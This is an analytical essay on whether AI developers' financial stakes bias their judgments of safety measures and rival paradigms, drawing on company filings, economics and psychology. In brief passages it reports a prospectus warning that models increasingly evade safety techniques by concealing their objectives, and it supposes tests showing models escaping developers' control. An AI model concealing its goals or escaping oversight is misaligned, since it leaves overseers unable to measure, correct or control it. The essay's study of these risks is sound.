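# Does commercial incumbency bias AI developers' judgments of safety approaches and rival technical paradigms?

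## What AI developers have at stake, and the argument that it biases them

An incumbent is a firm with an established product, technology or investment that a new approach could make less valuable. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are incumbents. They have promised hundreds of billions of dollars to one general way of building AI, and they also judge the alternatives to it and proposals for making it safe. Critics suspect that the money distorts these judgments. They think developers underrate competing methods and safety measures that would reduce their sales, and mostly do so sincerely. The usual reply is that the companies invested in this approach because the evidence favoured it, and that nobody else knows the technology as well.

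In this dispute, a stake is anything a person or firm could lose if a judgment goes one way, such as revenue, shares, money already invested, status or a research career. Bias is a tendency to err in the direction that suits the stake of the person or firm judging.

### Three companies and one method

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which opened the mass market for AI in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them largely to businesses. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, Amazon and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build large models in broadly the same way.

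All of them start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than on rules a programmer wrote. The developer first feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, such as repairing faulty software. Each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the score. Developers use this method to make models follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

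Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data with broadly these same methods. It is why the companies need so much capital.

A paradigm is a general way of building AI, including its methods, hardware and measures of success. Symbolic AI is an older rival to the dominant paradigm. People write facts and rules in a formal language, and the program applies them step by step to draw conclusions. Some researchers want to revive it, usually in combination with neural networks. If such a system matched today's models with a small fraction of the computing power, much of what the leading companies have bought and promised to buy would lose value.

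A safety approach is a research method, design choice or rule intended to keep AI from causing harm. One example is a rule against releasing a model until expert testers have tried, and failed, to get instructions for a biological weapon out of it. Safety approaches differ a good deal in how they affect a company's finances. Training on human feedback made chatbots safer and also much easier to sell, so a company has no financial reason to underrate it. It does have a financial reason to underrate a testing rule that holds back a product for three months. If the critics are right, developers will overrate the approaches that improve the product and underrate the ones that delay it, rather than being hostile to safety work in general.

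### The size of the stake

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put the proceeds at $81 billion and called the sale the biggest of its kind ever. The company's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the first version of the prospectus, put the computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion.

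OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come mostly from leaks and rest on looser definitions. At the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to press accounts gathered in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. In February it told investors that its future computing would cost about $600 billion. By July that figure had grown to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

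OpenAI also has to keep raising money. In early November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported new investment that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Forlini wrote that a month later OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round after cutting both the valuation and the amount it sought. A company in that position needs investors to keep believing that more computing power will produce better models and more sales.

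Alphabet is much larger, with third-quarter revenue of $127.6 billion, and has other businesses. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter, more than twice the figure of a year earlier, with $200 billion expected for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027. Alphabet now spends more cash than it takes in, and in June it sold $84.8 billion of shares to pay for the expansion. Its purchase commitments total $924.4 billion, though these cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported a further $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

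The three totals are similar in size but differ greatly relative to each company's revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. OpenAI's planned computing bill equals about seventeen years of revenue at its current rate, while Alphabet's commitments equal less than two. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure is a plan and the other two are contracts. Anthropic doesn't expect to need thirteen years, since its revenue grew twelvefold in one. The commitments are comfortable if growth continues but ruinous if it stops, and growth depends heavily on whether the next models are better than the last.

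Suppliers and investors share the developers' financial stake. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out data centres. The announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), also included a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing power from Nvidia. Two of the main outside parties with the money and knowledge to question OpenAI's strategy therefore profit from it as both owners and vendors.

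Employees also have a financial stake. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock. In the third quarter it also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, so staff presumably plan to give away some of the wealth that depends on the company. This makes their stake less selfish but no smaller, since people can care as much about a share price when the money is for a cause as when it is for themselves.

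### Why these companies' judgments matter

AI developers' mistaken opinions can affect more than their own companies, partly because these developers control the means of testing ideas. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe a decisive shift of AI research from universities to private laboratories, which hold the data, computing power and engineers. They argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest what those laboratories build. The value of many AI ideas becomes clear only at large scale, so an approach that the companies wrongly dismiss may never get the test that would reveal their mistake.

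Developers also decide when a model is safe enough to release. Outside evaluators take part, but the company usually writes the standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Much of this depends on judgment, perhaps more each year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported two warnings that Anthropic gave prospective investors. The first was that its models now write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The second was that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave may decline as a result. Where measurement weakens, developers have to rely more on their own judgment, so their stake in the outcome has more room to affect the decision.

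Developers also influence what governments hear about AI. They see a model's abilities months before anyone else does, and they employ large policy teams to explain them. They have also published their own safety policies, which specify the tests a model must undergo and the safeguards that must follow. Lawmakers who start from those policies are working from measures that the companies already find tolerable.

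### The argument in five premises

The case for bias runs as follows, with the finding that would defeat each step.

1. **Developers hold large stakes in particular approaches.** This fails if their money and standing would keep their value whichever approach won.
2. **Such stakes shift beliefs, and not only choices or public statements.** This fails if developers' staff privately believe the same things as equally informed people with nothing to lose.
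3. **The shift favours the incumbent approach.** This fails if developers' errors fall evenly on both sides, or lean toward rivals and toward caution.
4. **What insiders know does not make up for it.** This fails if people inside the companies judge more accurately than outsiders even on the questions where they have most to lose.
5. **Existing checks do not correct it.** This fails if boards, internal reviewers, auditors or competitors regularly overturn judgments that suited the company.

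The conclusion is that developers' judgments, by the time they reach the public, favor the developers' own approach. It depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

If the argument fails only in part, some concern remains, but which one depends on where it fails. If commercial stakes distort developers' public statements but not their beliefs, the problem is candour, and confidential interviews with staff would do much to fix it. If the stakes do distort beliefs but insiders' knowledge outweighs the error, insiders are still the best judges available, and their opinions only need to be given less weight. If the checks work, the practical task is to maintain them.

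The financial figures largely establish the first premise, with one qualification. Because data centres can run many kinds of program, the contracts tie the companies to AI that needs a great deal of computing power, but only loosely to any one network design or training method. A new kind of neural network that needed just as many chips would threaten some researchers' reputations but hardly any of the $895 billion. Financial bias should therefore show most clearly in how developers judge rules that would leave the data centres idle and methods that promise to do far more with far less computing.

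It is harder to establish what developers believe than what they do. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. These would be odd statements from a company trying to flatter its own product. But Mowshowitz, who read the same prospectus, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal company. The prospectus is not conclusive evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk, since investors may sue over one it left out, and a commercial reason to list them calmly.

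AI developers can also act against their financial interests. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The refusal shows that developers do not always follow their commercial stake. It is weaker evidence on whether that stake biases their beliefs about scaling, which were not in question.

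It is also less clear than critics tend to assume which way commercial stakes shift developers' judgments. A catastrophe would ruin the developer that caused it, and Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to take safety seriously, but a limited one, because the harm to others could exceed everything the company has to lose. Alphabet could both gain and lose from AI. Search brought in $63.4 billion last quarter, about half its revenue, and Gerut quoted a portfolio manager who described investors' fear of AI “cannibalizing the franchise”.

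In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and the company maintains that it will lose to its rivals without it. A firm with that plan has good reason to welcome a new paradigm if its own models find it first, but very little reason to conclude that handing AI research over to AI is too dangerous, because it would then have to give up the plan.

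Anthropic has built a check against this sort of pressure. By law, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

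## What would count as bias

Some judgments can be expressed as a number, such as the probability that a rival method will match today's best AI models within two years. The error in such a judgment is the difference between that number and what turned out to be true, counted as positive if it suited the judge's stake and negative if it did not. Bias is the average of these errors over many judgments, given the evidence available at the time. A judge can be wrong often, and badly, without being biased, as long as the positive and negative errors cancel out.

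Official forecasters already check themselves in this way. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (US Congressional Budget Office, 2023) used the average error of the agency's forecasts to look for statistical bias, and other measures for their accuracy and spread. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction: bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability, which adds to the total error separately. But he also used "bias" for the psychological mechanism that makes a person err in one direction. He said people feel they can recognise that mechanism in a single decision because it comes with a causal explanation. When an AI developer dismisses a cheap rival method that would have hurt its business, observers are likewise tempted to treat the motive as proof of bias.

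A single wrong forecast can occur without bias. Suppose a developer gives each of ten rival methods a 10% chance of success, and three succeed. Even if 10% was right for each, three or more would succeed by luck about 7% of the time. Twelve successes out of forty would be much stronger evidence of bias, since luck would produce at least that many less than once in a thousand times. Both calculations assume that the methods succeed or fail independently. In AI they often don't, because one surprise about how well large networks learn can make all forty forecasts wrong at once.

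The definition needs the clause about evidence because people can all be wrong in the same direction without being biased. *Bias*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book of that name, gives the example of people who once believed that the sun goes around the earth. They were all wrong in the same direction, but they were following the evidence they had. Nobody can look up what the evidence supported in a given year, so the best available substitute is the opinion of people who knew as much as the developers and had nothing at stake.

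### Six explanations for one refusal

Suppose a small company offers a leading AI developer a system that is part neural network and part symbolic program. Its inventors say it matches the developer's best model with a hundredth of the computing power. The developer turns it down and tells the press that the method will never work at scale. Two years later a competitor makes it work. At least six explanations fit these facts.

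The developer may have made an honest error. Its engineers may have read the results carefully, seen the hybrid fail on long tasks and reached the same conclusion as most competent people would. Such conclusions are usually right. An essay on the economics blog Digitopoly argues that the vast majority of new technologies that start out worse than existing ones stay worse, so a firm that rejected them all would usually be right, with a few spectacular misses. Honest errors can also run against a company's later interests. In an early email that OpenAI has since published, an insider wrote that AI was waiting for key ideas, and that massive computing clusters helped but "play a less important role". If that was a mistake, OpenAI's present stake in computing cannot explain it.

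In the second story, the engineers hold a motivated belief. They check the hybrid's results more harshly than they would their own, ask for a third replication, find a weakness in the test questions and stop reading. They don't lie, and each objection may be sound, but a month earlier they accepted a result of similar quality that favoured a larger network.

A developer may also believe every claim made for a method but decline it because the method is worth less to it than to someone else. This can be a sound choice, though outsiders can easily mistake it for bias. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) models firms that already own factories, sales networks or brands suited to one line of technology. Such a firm can rationally pick the less promising technology if it makes better use of what the firm owns. The firms in the model calculate correctly, although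 "prisms" in the title suggests distorted vision. An AI developer with data centres full of chips designed for large networks might likewise reject a method that runs badly on them, while privately considering it the better idea.

Perhaps only the press statement was wrong, and the executives privately gave the hybrid an even chance but said "never" because investors were listening. Outsiders rarely get to compare a company's public position with its private reasons, but OpenAI's emails allow a mild comparison. OpenAI published a message in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Elon Musk that the "open" in the name did not require the organisation to share its science. Musk answered "Yup". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes more of the message, in which Sutskever adds that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for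 recruitment purposes". Neither man misstated a fact about the technology, but anyone who took the early openness purely as a scientific principle would have misread it.

A selection effect can produce agreement without distorting anyone's judgment. Researchers who believed in symbolic methods never applied to this developer, or left when it committed entirely to scaling. The remaining staff are sincere and may have good reasons for their view, but their agreement is weak evidence about the hybrid.

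Similarly, a company that compares several methods and backs the one with the highest estimated value has probably overestimated it. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value are individually unbiased, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. A company is therefore likely to be somewhat overconfident in the method it chose, even if nobody there cares which method wins, unless it corrects for having picked the one with the highest estimate.

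Finally, the evidence may never have reached the people who decided. Perhaps a junior researcher reproduced the hybrid's results, but the researcher's manager passes on only findings that improve the flagship model, so the executives reasoned well from skewed evidence. This kind of organisational filtering can result from a sound decision. A company that rightly spends nothing on a rival method also learns very little about it, and after three years its low opinion of the method may be badly out of date.

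Motivated belief, selection and filters all count as bias here because each can move the average judgment toward the developer's commercial interest. Honest error does not count, because over many independent cases it favors neither side. A sound choice under different payoffs does not distort the belief behind it. When a statement is insincere, the speaker's belief may be accurate, but the public hears a biased version of it.

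Selection is a problem for the five-premise argument because it would make a developer's staff differ from equally informed outsiders even though no stake had changed anyone's mind. It would also need a different remedy, since paying people in cash instead of shares doesn't change who applied for the job.

### The replacement effect in numbers

Payoffs alone can produce much of the pattern that critics complain about. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer hold the same beliefs about a new technology, its cost and its market. The technology would cost 50 to develop, earn 120 and replace the incumbent's old product, which earns 100. The newcomer has no old product to lose, so it would gain 70, and it invests. The incumbent would earn only 20 more than it does now, which would leave it 30 worse off after development costs, so it declines.

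Arrow (1962) argued in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist's reward for a major invention is the new profit minus the old, while an inventor who supplies a competitive industry can collect all of the new profit. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect. In the example, the incumbent would develop the technology only if it earned more than 150, whereas the newcomer needs it to earn more than 50.

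In that part of Arrow's model, though, nobody else can invent anything, so a monopolist that declines to invest keeps its 100. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what would happen if a newcomer could get the invention instead. Suppose the newcomer would earn 60 in competition with the old product, and the old product's profit would fall from 100 to 30. The newcomer would then pay at most 60 for the technology, while the incumbent would pay up to 90, because it earns 120 if it gets the technology and 30 if it doesn't. So the incumbent invests first, to keep the rival out. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, attributes the result to a monopolist earning more than two competitors would earn between them, in this case 120 against 90.

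Gilbert's conditions for this kind of pre-emption include near certainty that the highest spender wins, a patent that leaves newcomers no other way into the market, and no possibility of a deal between newcomer and incumbent. Salant (1982) disputed the last condition in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell patent rights to each other, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, and the incumbent no longer outspends it.

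The economist Reinganum changed a different assumption, so that in her model research spending raises the chance of a discovery but doesn't guarantee one, and the replacement effect returns. An incumbent invests less than its challenger when the new technology would make the old one worthless. But Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the old technology remains a close substitute and the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. New products make it even harder to say which firm invests more, because a firm that can sell the old and new versions to different customers gives up less by innovating.

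The leading AI developers fit neither model well. None of them is safe from the others, and Arrow treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers can attack as closer to competition. A developer also could not easily buy exclusive rights to a new way of building AI, since ideas in the field spread through papers and departing staff. Igami has estimated how strong both forces were among makers of hard disk drives, but no such estimate exists in this literature for AI. For now, a developer's refusal to fund a rival approach is weak evidence that it misjudges the approach. Funding one is also weak evidence that the developer believes in it, because the developer may only want to develop it before anyone else does.

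### Five tests

The refusal alone is not enough to distinguish the six explanations. The table lists what one would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied.

| Explanation | Scored private forecasts | Own money | When the stake changes | When a rule burdens only a rival | With names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No lean over many questions | Fits the stated view | View stays | Same objection | Same verdict |
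| Motivated belief | Lean toward the stake | Fits the stated view | View shifts | Objection weakens | Verdict shifts |
| Different payoffs | No lean | Fits the private view | Decision shifts, view stays | Objection weakens | Same verdict |
| Insincere statement | No lean | Contradicts the statement | Statement shifts | Objection weakens | Same private verdict |
| Selection effect | Group leans | Fits the stated view | View stays | Same objection | Same verdict |
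| Organisational filter | Leaders lean more than staff | Fits the stated view | View stays until news arrives | Same objection | Same verdict on the same evidence |

Scored forecasts are the most direct test of bias. Researchers would ask a developer's staff, in confidence, for probabilities on questions with a fixed date, and put the same questions to equally informed people without a stake. Once the outcomes are known, a standard statistical check compares them with the forecasts, which should match on average. Engineers and executives should be scored separately if possible. If the engineers forecast rival methods well and the executives forecast them badly, information is probably not reaching the executives.

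A clear lean in the scores does not establish its cause. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, each with at least 20 quarters of predictions. Ninety predicted too little growth on average. On the usual assumption that errors in both directions are equally bad, 29 failed a test of unbiasedness that about five should fail by chance. But when the analysis allowed forecasters to dislike overpredicting more than underpredicting, the failure rate on tests of rationality dropped to roughly what chance would produce. Only a modest asymmetry was needed.

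The forecasters may therefore have been rational but preferred to err on the low side. A safety tester who would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one real danger would also err mostly in one direction, and so might an executive who fears missing a breakthrough more than funding a failure. Elliott and colleagues also warned that the tests have little statistical power with so few predictions per person. AI developers publish far fewer forecasts precise enough to score.

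**What people do with their own money** is better for detecting insincerity. If an executive says publicly that scaling has years to run but sells every share at the first opportunity, there is reason to doubt that the executive believes it. Economists applied this test to managers who securitised mortgages before the 2008 crash by looking at how those managers handled their own housing. Personal investments cannot show whether a sincere belief is accurate, because people will also risk money on beliefs they hold through motivated reasoning. They are also hard to interpret, since employees sell shares to buy houses or spread their risk, and keep them because of tax, loyalty or rules against selling.

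**A change in the stake** can separate motivated belief from selection, in which people join a developer because they already share its views. If a researcher leaves a developer, gives up the shares and soon rates rival methods more highly, the stake may have been sustaining the earlier view. But people often leave because their views have already changed, and many acquire a new stake when they go, such as a start-up built on the rival method or a reputation as a critic. The evidence is clearest when the stake changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion, for instance when a merger brings a rival's product into the researcher's own company. Even then, an unchanged view doesn't rule out bias, because pride and habit can preserve a belief after the financial incentive has gone.

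**A consistent developer raises the same objection when a rule burdens only a rival.** Kelly ties fairness to treating like cases alike, and a referee who calls fouls on only one team violates this. Suppose a developer that keeps its models' weights secret opposes a testing rule because nobody can yet measure the danger reliably. It should make the same objection to a rule that covers only companies that publish their weights. Critics should be consistent too, so a campaigner who calls a safety evaluation meaningless when a model passes should still say so when a model fails.

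No two cases are exactly alike, and a company may have a real reason for treating them differently. For example, published numbers cannot be recalled once a danger appears. If a company's objection fades when a rival pays, we still can't tell whether the company deceived itself or simply lobbied. Consistent judgments can also be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical referee who favours neither team but wrongly penalises the attacking player every time a defender steps in the way.

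**Blind review** comes closest to an experiment. One group of reviewers sees a set of results under the developer's name, another sees the same results under a rival's name, and a third sees no name. If the verdicts differ, the name is affecting them. Paradigms are harder to hide than names, since any expert can tell a symbolic program from a large neural network. Reviewers could judge the outputs alone, but they would then lack much of what they need to know about cost and reliability. Hiding names also doesn't correct for how reviewers and results are selected. If all the reviewers learned the field by working on large networks, they may apply the same unsuitable standard to every method, and they won't see results that a company never wrote up.

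### A biased judge who is right, and a founder who believed first

Kelly's book describes a person who believes, without any evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous, in a case where the belief is true. An AI executive could be in the same position. Suppose the evidence gives the next large model a 60% chance of meeting its targets, but an executive who would have backed scaling whatever the results were says 99%. If the model meets its targets, the executive looks better on that outcome alone than a careful colleague who said 60%. But the executive's estimate was 39 points higher than the evidence supported. Over many similar bets, about four in ten would fail, and the overconfidence would become visible.

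So the executive was both biased and right. Kishore (2024), in *Bias*, another review of the book, reports Kelly's view that a biased process can produce an unbiased outcome, and that a true belief produced by bias is still not knowledge. In the dispute about AI, the success of scaling so far therefore does not show that its backers are unbiased, and proof that they were biased would not show that scaling is about to fail. Asking the backers whether they are biased won't settle the question either. Kelly argues that introspection is itself a biased way to look for one's own biases, because people tend to find themselves innocent. This applies equally to developers' critics.

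Bias is harder to identify in a founder's case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email, sent months before OpenAI existed, in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He concluded "almost definitely not", and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman has since repeated versions of that argument as the head of a company worth over a trillion dollars, but the company's shares cannot have caused a belief he held before they existed.

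That rules out one way bias could arise, but not others. People who thought society could stop AI had much less reason to found AI companies, so founders as a group may overestimate its inevitability even if none of them ever changed their mind. Altman may already have had a prospective stake in 2015, since the email pointed toward a project that someone would have to lead. A stake can also make people hold on to a belief they already held. A useful test would compare the founders with people who agreed with Altman in 2015 but never joined an AI company. If those people have since become much less sure that nobody can stop AI, and the founders have not after seeing the same events, the founders' stake is a plausible reason for the difference.

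## How a stake can change what people believe

A stake can mislead someone who is trying to be honest only by affecting how they reason. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that people who mainly want to be accurate search their memory and weigh evidence in the ways they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ways most likely to produce it. People who want a particular conclusion still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, so their wish has little effect where the evidence is plain.

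In AI, the evidence is clear on some questions and very unclear on others. An engineer can't easily persuade herself that a model passed a test it failed. She can much more easily believe what suits her about whether the test measures anything dangerous, or whether a rival method that fails today would work with a thousand times the computing power. If Kunda is right, developers' stakes should distort their answers most when the evidence is unclear.

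People also treat good and bad news differently, at least when the news is about themselves. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, reviews two experiments in which researchers paid people to estimate accurately how they ranked in intelligence or looks, and gave them several rounds of true feedback. Participants adjusted their estimates less after bad news than after good news, and many paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random. In another experiment, people acted as buyers or sellers at a future price, and their predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain, even though they earned money for accuracy.

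### Two sides of a lawsuit

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which a plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They assigned the students to sides at random and gave everyone the same 27 pages of testimony and reports. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a reward for guessing close to the true figure of $30,560. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied.

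In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Both sides had the same information and earned the most by guessing honestly.

In an earlier experiment with the same case, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some pairs learned their side before reading the case file and others only afterward. Pairs who knew their side from the start failed to settle more often than the others. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their own work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people who already have a side weigh the same material differently.

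The order matters for AI researchers too. A researcher who spent ten years comparing methods at a university before joining a developer resembles the students who read the file first, while one who learned the field while working at a developer read most of the evidence after taking a side.

Babcock and Loewenstein also found a self-serving bias among real negotiators, in a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a student's mistake. Warning students about the bias didn't help. They expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

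When students listed the weaknesses of their own case before guessing, the gap shrank to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Some of the improvement may have come from a hint in the instructions, where plaintiffs read that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants read that they are often higher.

The stake in this experiment was a few points toward a course grade, so even a small stake can evidently lead people to read a file in a self-serving way. But the experiment did not vary the size of the stake, so it can't show how much worse the bias would get with millions of dollars in shares at risk.

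### How denial spreads in a group

Bénabou asked when one person's wishful thinking makes wishful thinking by others more likely. In his model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same news about its prospects, so nobody has to infer anything from what the others do. The news is usually good. When it is bad, each member either accepts it or finds a way to ignore it, forget it or explain it away.

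Members then spend some time looking forward to the outcome. Hope is pleasant and dread is unpleasant, and Bénabou counts both as real gains and losses. During this period each member decides whether to keep working on the project, based on what he or she now believes. Finally the results arrive. Each member's result is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where effort is either 0 or 1, θ is the value of the project and α is the weight of one's own choice. After bad news θ is lower and can be negative, in which case further work does damage.

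Denial therefore lets members feel somewhat better about the future but leads them to a bad decision. Even that comfort is limited, because members know their own habits, and those who tend to forget bad news can't be much reassured by remembering none.

In a simple example, two owner-run firms are developing the same technology, which has a 90% chance of being sound. Each firm's result depends half on its own choice and half on the other's, the most dependence the model allows between two firms. If both press on, each earns 10 if the technology is sound and loses 20 if it is flawed. If only one presses on and the technology is flawed, both lose 10. Pressing on takes effort worth 2, and stopping takes none. The owners give equal weight to anticipation and results, and ignoring news carries no direct penalty.

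Now suppose the news is bad, and the other owner ignores it and presses on. An owner who accepts the news will stop, dread a loss of 10 and then suffer it, for a total of −20. An owner who ignores the news loses 2 in effort and eventually another 20, but in the meantime is 90% confident that the technology is sound and enjoys anticipating an expected gain of 7. The total is −15, so denial is better by 5.

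If the other owner accepts the news and stops, an owner who does the same has no losses to dread or suffer. Denial would take 2 in effort, lead to 10 in losses and bring at most 10 in pleasant anticipation, leaving the owner at least 2 worse off.

| | Other owner accepts the news | Other owner ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the news** | 0 | −20 |
| **Ignore it** | −2 | −15 |

Each owner does best by copying the other, so the same two people, with the same news and payoffs, can end up either both realistic or both in denial. One owner's denial makes the other's real situation worse, and therefore harder to face. Bénabou calls this the principle of mutually assured delusion.

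Both outcomes are possible only if the harm from other people's denial is large enough. Writing q for the probability of good news, and θH and θL for the project's value after good and bad news, Bénabou's condition is

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the right side is 0.5 × 20 = 10. The owners must also care a moderate amount about anticipation, which here means between about 0.7 and 1.2 times as much as they care about results. Below that range both accept the news, and above it both ignore it. If the other firm's choice determined only a tenth of each result, the right side would fall to 2, and each owner would accept bad news whatever the other did.

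When one firm's misplaced optimism helps the other, one owner's denial discourages the other's. Suppose the project is still worth 6 after bad news if both owners continue, but effort now costs 4.7 and the owners give anticipation only a fifth of the weight of results. An owner who accepted the news would stop, because half of 6 doesn't cover the effort. Ignoring the news leaves an owner at least 0.3 worse off if the other continues, because the truth is then easier to bear, but up to 0.3 better off if the other stops and the truth is bleaker. Bénabou's examples of this kind include team sports and ordinary, safe mortgage lending, where a little too much enthusiasm helps colleagues. His examples of the harmful kind include Enron and Lehman Brothers.

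Beliefs pass down from leaders for the same reason. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager ignores bad news, but the manager loses very little if workers try too hard. So workers have a strong motive to share the manager's optimism, while the manager has hardly any motive to share theirs. Over a range of payoffs in the model, if the manager always denies bad news, workers do too, and if the manager always accepts it, so do they, without the manager having to punish or persuade anyone.

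Averaged over good and bad news, a shared habit of denial leaves each owner in the first example worse off by 4.2. Most of that loss, 2.7, comes when the news is good, because owners who know they ignore bad news can never be sure the good news is real. Before any news arrives, they would gain by promising to protect dissenters, though they may be unwilling to listen to the dissenters afterwards.

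A group can also avoid learning bad news in the first place. In a second version of the model, people forget nothing but dislike learning early how a risk will turn out. They can choose not to find out, and they become less willing to find out when their colleagues' ignorance adds to the risks they face. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be not running a test because the result might be worrying.

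### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures that involve new and complex technology, are generally profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and are hard for the people involved to get out of. The leading AI developers fit this description well, but how well the model applies to them depends on what the bad news is about.

The harmful case is plausible when the news is about safety. Suppose tests suggest that models can escape their developers' control, and one company ignores the results. An accident could cause direct harm and also bring lawsuits, bans and lost customers for every developer. That would give each company's staff more to dread if they took the results seriously.

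News that scaling has stopped working is harder to classify. A rival that keeps building data centres after such news may mostly waste its own money, which could help its competitors. But it could also flood the market with computing power and frighten investors away from the whole industry. One version of Bénabou's model covers assets that owners can't sell quickly, such as unfinished buildings. When others keep building after bad news, the eventual price falls further. This makes new building less profitable, but it also makes the existing stock more painful to value honestly, and the second effect can outweigh the first if the stock is large enough. Data centres resemble such assets, as do contracts that a developer can't cancel.

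In this version, an owner who has already invested more is more likely to continue after bad news. This is a form of escalation of commitment, which the psychologist Barry Staw studied in the 1970s. Staw asked business students to play executives dividing research money between a company's divisions. Students whose own earlier choice of division had turned out badly gave that division more money than students who had inherited the choice. Later researchers have not always reproduced the effect. Further investment is also not always escalation, since finishing a half-built data centre can be sensible even for someone who regrets starting it.

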